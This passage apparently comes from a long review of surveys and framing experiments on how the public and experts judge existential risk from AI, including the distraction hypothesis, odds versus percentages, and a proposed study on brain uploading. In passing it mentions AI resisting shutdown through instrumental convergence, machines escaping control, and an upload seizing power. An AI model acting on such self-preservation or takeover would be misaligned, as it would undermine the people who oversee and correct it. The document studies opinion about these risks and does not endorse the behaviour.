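Even so, this group seems gloomier than LEAP's experts. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance of an AI event killing 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying these suggests about a 16% chance by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a higher chance, 21.5%, even though their date was earlier and their threshold was a million deaths rather than 50. The comparison is rough, because medians can't strictly be multiplied and the 21.5%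 is a mean, which a few very worried people could raise. The groups also differed, since Saeri and colleagues recruited people who work on AI risk, including governance specialists and staff of government safety institutes.

The experts thought that practical, affordable safeguards would make most of the 24 risks less severe, but that each would still have more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophe. One wrote that dangerous capabilities are hard to predict because they emerge as developers build larger systems. Another expected cyberattacks to be "a permanent fixture". These comments help show what the percentages mean, since the same number can refer to a machine that escapes control or to a permanent increase in crime.

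### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Experts might disagree about AI risk because some have never encountered the main arguments for danger. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by asking 111 people, mostly machine learning academics, how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to keep running. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

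People who knew AI safety ideas tended to be more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field infers that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that AI risks are overstated has other possible explanations. Someone who is already worried about AI has a reason to read about its dangers, so the worry may come first. About one in ten respondents worked in AI safety, most of them from a single fellowship programme. This group knew the terms and was by far the least likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, so it could produce much of the correlation by itself. The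 correlation was also weak, at 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Only a tenth of the people Field emailed replied.

In the full sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so some people must have agreed with both statements. These sceptics may think that extinction gets too much publicity but still want somebody to work on preventing it.

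The deeper disagreement seems to be about what AI is. Field found one set of beliefs in which future AI is a tool without goals of its own that people can switch off, and another in which it develops drives towards self-preservation and control. Public debate is divided in a similar way. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will find a warning about extinction odd, and knowing a technical term wouldn't necessarily change that.

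### Who is more alarmed?

The public seems more alarmed than AI researchers in general. It sees fewer benefits, and 27% of voters think extinction is likely, while the median researcher in 2023 gave it a 5% chance. But the researchers' answers are three years old, and nobody has asked researchers and the public the same extinction question at the same time. Some researchers would certainly have said that extinction is likely too.

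AI safety leaders seem at least as worried as voters. A quarter of them put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50% or more, and about the same share of voters called extinction likely. The leaders' question covered a wider range of outcomes, so the match is partly a coincidence. Still, a substantial minority of specialists share the public fear that AI will probably destroy humanity, even if films may have helped shape that fear. Superforecasters differ most from the public on extinction, but they are more confident than any other group that AI will cause a smaller disaster.

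The groups differ more in how much attention they give the danger. Safety leaders have made it their work, whereas 6% of voters list AI among their two main issues and 3% of AI researchers name existential risk as their main worry. The claim that discussion of uploading turns into fear of machines is about what people bring up unprompted, so the 6% and 3% figures are better evidence on it than Quinnipiac's 73%. They suggest that most people who express fear of extinction when a pollster mentions it would not bring it up themselves.

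## What framing experiments show

Headlines about AI destroying humanity make readers rate that danger slightly higher, and don't seem to make them care less about the harm AI does now. Full-length articles about AI's everyday risks have changed opinions more. By far the largest change came when researchers asked college graduates for odds instead of a percentage and gave them examples of rare events. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction fell by a factor of 750,000. These studies concern designed AI or extinction in general. Nobody seems to have published a randomised test of threatening messages about uploading.

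### Four things a message can change

A message about AI risk can change how likely people think the danger is, how much they worry about it, what they know and which policies they support, but these don't always change together. Someone might read that a capable AI system would have reasons to resist being switched off, understand the argument, and find it so far-fetched that she lowers her estimate of the danger. Someone else might keep the same estimate but start to worry because he had never thought about the danger before.

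Researchers have mostly measured beliefs about AI, and sometimes support for policies. None of the studies below tested whether people understood the danger better afterwards.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk from AI reduces concern about its present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

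Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 different people on Prolific. They preregistered the experiments, recording their predictions and methods in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

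Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about catastrophic risks from AI, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across groups.

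Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up an outcome's probability with its seriousness, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions.

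They had preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines did nothing, three or four of 69 tests would probably look significant at the usual 5% threshold, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values for the number of tests. A lower p-value is stronger evidence of a real effect, and 0.05 is the usual cut-off. These were the effects of the headlines about catastrophe:

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
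|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
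| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In the first experiment, ratings of immediate harms also rose, perhaps because an alarming story makes AI seem more powerful in general. Those ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms.

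Only one result points towards distraction. In the second experiment, the perceived impact of immediate harms fell, perhaps because losing a job seems less serious just after reading about the end of humanity. The fall narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third experiment found a slight rise. The average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points on the ten-point scale, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2 points. A small effect on perceived impact is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

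In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. But they rated the two as about equal in impact, which is odd because a catastrophe for humanity should score higher than biased software. They may have given a high number to anything that sounded serious. If so, the impact scale would be poor at detecting changes in concern.

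These ratings also came straight after a single set of headlines. They can't show what months of such coverage would do.

### Readers, newspapers and regulators

In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, goes further and calls the distraction claim untrue. It objects to Hoes's use of the phrase "sci-fi doom" in announcing the result, but argues that any bias she had would have been against this finding.

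The experiments don't show whether discussing existential risk distracts institutions from other harms. A reader can rate every harm as very serious, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page and a regulator has limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the result weighs against distraction among individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

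*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the institutional version of the argument into steps. Critics first have to show that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as more hype and investment, or more prominence for technology executives. They then have to show that these effects draw attention away from present harms. According to the paper, the first step is doubtful in the case of investment, because a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, which then made people worry about faster development. More investment also wouldn't necessarily lead anyone to neglect present harms.

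The paper gives more weight to the point about executives, because a company leader who resists regulation and offers self-regulation instead could well divert attention from what the company is doing now. It also accepts that warnings could distract people if they are very abstract, concern only systems that don't yet exist and explicitly play down current harms. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about catastrophe dealt only with existential threats, so a warning that dismisses concern about bias or lost jobs might have a different effect.

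Researchers could test for displacement by counting articles about bias and jobs in the weeks after extinction makes headlines. The counts described earlier give little sign that extinction had come to dominate coverage by 2024. But a count of published articles doesn't show which stories editors dropped, and those counts predate the much louder debate of September 2026.

### What a full article does

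In an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025, just over 3,000 Americans read a one-sentence definition of AI. They took part in May 2024 and came from a panel matched to the census on age, gender, education, region and race. One group read nothing else, a second also read a 426-word mock news article about AI's benefits, and a third read a 405-word one about its risks. Both articles covered the same topics. On education, for example, the benefits article described teaching tailored to each student, while the risks article warned that students might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers.

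Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how each article changed the average answer compared with the definition alone.

| What participants rated | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| How positive AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life will be | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
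| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Trust in science to overcome problems | No clear change | −0.22 |
| Whether scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

The article about risks changed beliefs roughly twice as much as the one about benefits. People may give more weight to bad news, or the risk article may have been more persuasive. The published text gives identical figures for two different questions, one comparing benefits with risks and the other on support for development, so one pair may be a copying error.

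The article changed beliefs about AI's effects much more than support for regulating it, so a campaigner who wanted regulation would overestimate its success by looking only at how pessimistic it made people about AI. It also reduced trust in science, which a campaigner might not intend. In a Dutch experiment with 658 participants, an alarmist article about disinformation from generative AI similarly reduced readers' trust in journalism as a whole.

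One weakness of the comparison with the control group is that the researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The control group finished with 1,330 people, and the two article groups with 829 and 877. If the groups started out equal in size, this rule removed more than a third of the people who were given an article, and those who remained were probably more patient or more interested. Comparing the two article groups with each other avoids most of this problem. Their beliefs about AI's effects differed by 1.2 points.

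The article about risks dealt mainly with errors, surveillance, unfeeling robots and harm to everyday life rather than extinction, so it doesn't show what effect a warning of extinction alone would have.

An earlier experiment came closer to testing such a warning. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* compared a sentence about social progress with a "Pandora's box" sentence, which mentioned many dangers, including the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read the sentence about progress, 55% among those who read the warning, and 58% among those who read neither.

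In the same experiment, some participants saw pictures of menacing AIs from films, but the pictures did not influence their opinions. Journalists who illustrate an article with a Terminator may be doing less damage than their critics suppose. However, seeing one picture in a survey is very different from watching such films for years, and people who had already absorbed the image might not react to seeing it again.

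The messenger may also matter less than expected. In an experiment on the environmental effects of AI, it made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. If the same is true of warnings about extinction, Stephen Hawking's fame may have mattered in 2014 mainly because it got his warning published and shared.

### Messages that mobilise

Campaigners want to know what to say to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

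Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. Participants therefore saw each message three or four times on average. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and rarely as the least.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the exact words.

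With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can greatly lower a theme's average. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero, meaning that people chose the other two as best and worst about equally often. Existential risk might also have scored somewhat better with different messages.

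The scores are relative, so they show which message a campaign should choose but not how many people it would persuade. A participant who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages could give the same answers as one who would sign after none of them, because both have to pick a best and a worst message in every question. Participants also did not have to sign anything or contact a politician.

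Trippenbach and colleagues also held focus groups. Participants cared deeply about jobs but seldom saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Even the winning theme may therefore lead to less political action than its score suggests.

The test also did not measure accuracy. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want more public pressure for AI regulation, and they say so openly. They consider the argument for existential risk sound but think it makes a poor slogan. They plan to mobilise people over everyday concerns to create demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. If the plan worked, many people might support such rules without ever hearing the argument that matters most to the campaigners.

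Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why extinction is a hard subject to campaign on. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The test measured none of these. Trippenbach and colleagues also mention a partial counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced opinion and policy. They attribute its success to millions of viewers remembering bombed cities. Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew a huge audience in September 2026, so people will at least look at a warning about extinction, but the size of the audience doesn't show whether they then act on it.

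### An evening at Harvard

Headlines and slogans leave out most of the argument that AI poses an existential risk. In March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard to hear it at greater length from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

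In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked attendees an adapted version of the 2023 survey's question about extinction or severe disempowerment, both before and after the event. They told attendees to assume that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded, and had them choose one of seven probability ranges. Among the 89 people whose two answers could be matched, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

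The 20-point jump in the median exaggerates how much people changed. The mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median of 89 answers is the 45th when they are put in order. If 44 people had already chosen 60% or more before the talk, one more person doing so afterwards would have moved the median up a whole range.

People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their answers more:

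| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among the experts comes from two of the ten and could easily be chance, though notably none raised their estimate. This fits the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which months of argument changed few minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had incentives to share their best arguments. An hour of discussion seems to affect people who haven't yet formed a view more than months of discussion affect people who already have one.

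Random changes of mind can't easily explain the rise, since 29 people moved up and only 6 moved down. But without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the arguments. Some attendees may have given a higher number because they had just listened to a confident speaker and knew what he hoped to hear, though the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares could have tested this by randomly inviting half of those interested to a different evening and surveying them at the same times.

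The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and 93% of the matched group already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That left little room for agreement to increase, and it rose to 96%. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because the talk didn't impress them, the matched group's results would overstate how persuasive the talk was.

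Kestin and Soares collected the familiarity ratings only after the event. Someone who found the talk full of surprises might have concluded that she had known very little beforehand, which would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they are. Soares, a co-author of the paper, also gave the talk that the survey evaluated. Kestin and Soares discuss several of the other limitations, but an independent team should repeat the test with a control group and ask people again a month later.

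### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The best-known result on equivalence framing in this field comes from a public survey that accompanied the forecasting tournament.

The organisers asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, they gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including the 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands on tails, the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and the 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. They then asked these people to complete the phrase "1 in X" for human extinction, and the median answer was 1 in 15 million.

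The first answer, a 5% chance of extinction this century, is 750,000 times as high as the second, 1 in 15 million. The first makes extinction nearly twice as likely as rolling a double six, while the second makes it less likely than a newborn becoming president. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a ratio of 600,000.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, cites the 750,000-fold ratio as proof that a question's wording can bias answers enormously. Connacher Murphy, who helped write the report on that panel, replied that the ratio reflects the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities, and that Bouchard was confusing this with framing, which Murphy takes to be mainly about how a question is phrased.

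The examples are one likely cause. A list that includes lightning and the presidency makes tiny numbers seem like reasonable answers and gives people something to compare extinction with. The median answer was just below the probability in the presidential example, which is about what someone would write if they felt that extinction was "even less likely than that".

Habit may also contribute. A reader commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points out that people usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for elections. People asked for a percentage may therefore think of a number between 5 and 95, while those asked for odds may think of something rare.

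People also round small probabilities. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a 2018 survey of 395 Americans, participants typed a percentage for the chance of extinction within 50 years. A third typed 0 and another 19% typed 1, while only 5% gave a number in between. A commenter suggests that someone who thinks extinction extremely unlikely may type 1% because it feels like the bottom of the scale. An actual estimate of one in a million would then be recorded as 1%, which is 10,000 times larger.

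Medians can also be unstable when opinion divides in this way. The 2018 survey describes earlier studies by Spencer Greenberg in which two groups, each of more than 200 people, answered an identically worded question about extinction within 50 years. One group's median was 1% and the other's was 0.00001%, a ratio of 100,000. Across Greenberg's studies, the means varied only from 11% to 18%. If about half of a group thinks extinction is practically impossible and the other half gives it at least a 1% chance, a few people's answers can determine whether the median is near zero or at least 1%. Part of the 750,000-fold ratio could have arisen this way, without everyone drastically changing their answer.

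Smaller changes in wording may not matter. The 2018 survey asked some people about the chance that humans would "go extinct" and others about the chance that they would "be wiped out", and the two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

Reading a probability affects people differently from having to supply one. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "5%" less risky than "1 in 20", and "1 in 20" less risky than "5 in 100". On this evidence, expressing a warning as odds should make it slightly more alarming, but asking people for odds produced far less alarming estimates. This difference is a reason to suspect that the examples in the tournament's survey accounted for much of the reduction. The paper advises communicators to give a number in more than one form, and not to ask readers to compare "1 in X" figures with different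 values of X.

An experiment could separate the effect of the answer format from that of the examples by giving four groups different versions of the question. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in odds. Within each pair, one group would see examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and the other would see common ones, such as rolling a five with a die. If the examples are responsible, the groups that see rare events should give low estimates in either format. A commenter on the tournament announcement proposed much the same test.

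Wording affects experts' answers too. Bouchard mentions a survey in which AI researchers' median date for human-level AI differed by 69 years depending on whether they were asked about automating all "tasks" or all "occupations". Murphy replies that the two words don't necessarily mean the same thing. Still, few people would expect the two dates to be that far apart.

One result from the tournament's survey was similar whether people answered in percentages or in odds. Their median estimate for extinction from any cause was 2.5 times their median for extinction caused by AI in the percentage format, and 2 times in the odds format. The public may therefore have a fairly stable sense of which dangers are greater, even though the size of any single estimate means very little.

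### Nobody has tested this on uploading

No published experiment seems to have randomly given people different accounts of the danger from uploading and then measured their beliefs. Claims about how such accounts affect people's understanding of uploading are therefore inferred from research on AI.

That inference is risky. Hoes and Gilardi's participants had probably been hearing about AI, jobs and misinformation for a year or more, so five headlines were unlikely to displace those concerns. Most people know much less about uploading. If they are like the newcomers at Harvard, a single article could shape their whole idea of it, and a warning about designed AI might replace a tentative worry about the uploaded person.

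A direct test would begin with a short, neutral explanation of brain emulation for everyone. A final paragraph would then differ between four groups:

- a control group would read about how laboratories scan brains
- a second group would read about a company that tortures an upload
- a third would read about an upload that copies itself and seizes power
- a fourth would read about a designed AI that escapes human control, much as readers of the 2014 op-ed did

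Participants would write down whatever worried them about uploading before seeing any list of dangers. They would then rate how likely and how worrying each danger was, and say whether governments should fund, restrict or ban the research. A separate quiz would test their understanding, perhaps with questions about whether anyone has uploaded a human, whether a chatbot trained on someone's diary is an emulation of that person, and whether engineers would need a theory of intelligence to copy a brain.

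With about 390 people in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who answered a quiz question correctly. They should repeat the questions a month later, because an effect that fades within minutes would matter little to public debate.

The quiz would help interpret any change in what people feared. If readers of the paragraph about designed AI worried more about a machine takeover but did as well on the quiz as everyone else, the paragraph would have changed their concerns without confusing them. If more of them also thought an upload was a kind of chatbot, the paragraph would have left them with a worse understanding of uploading.
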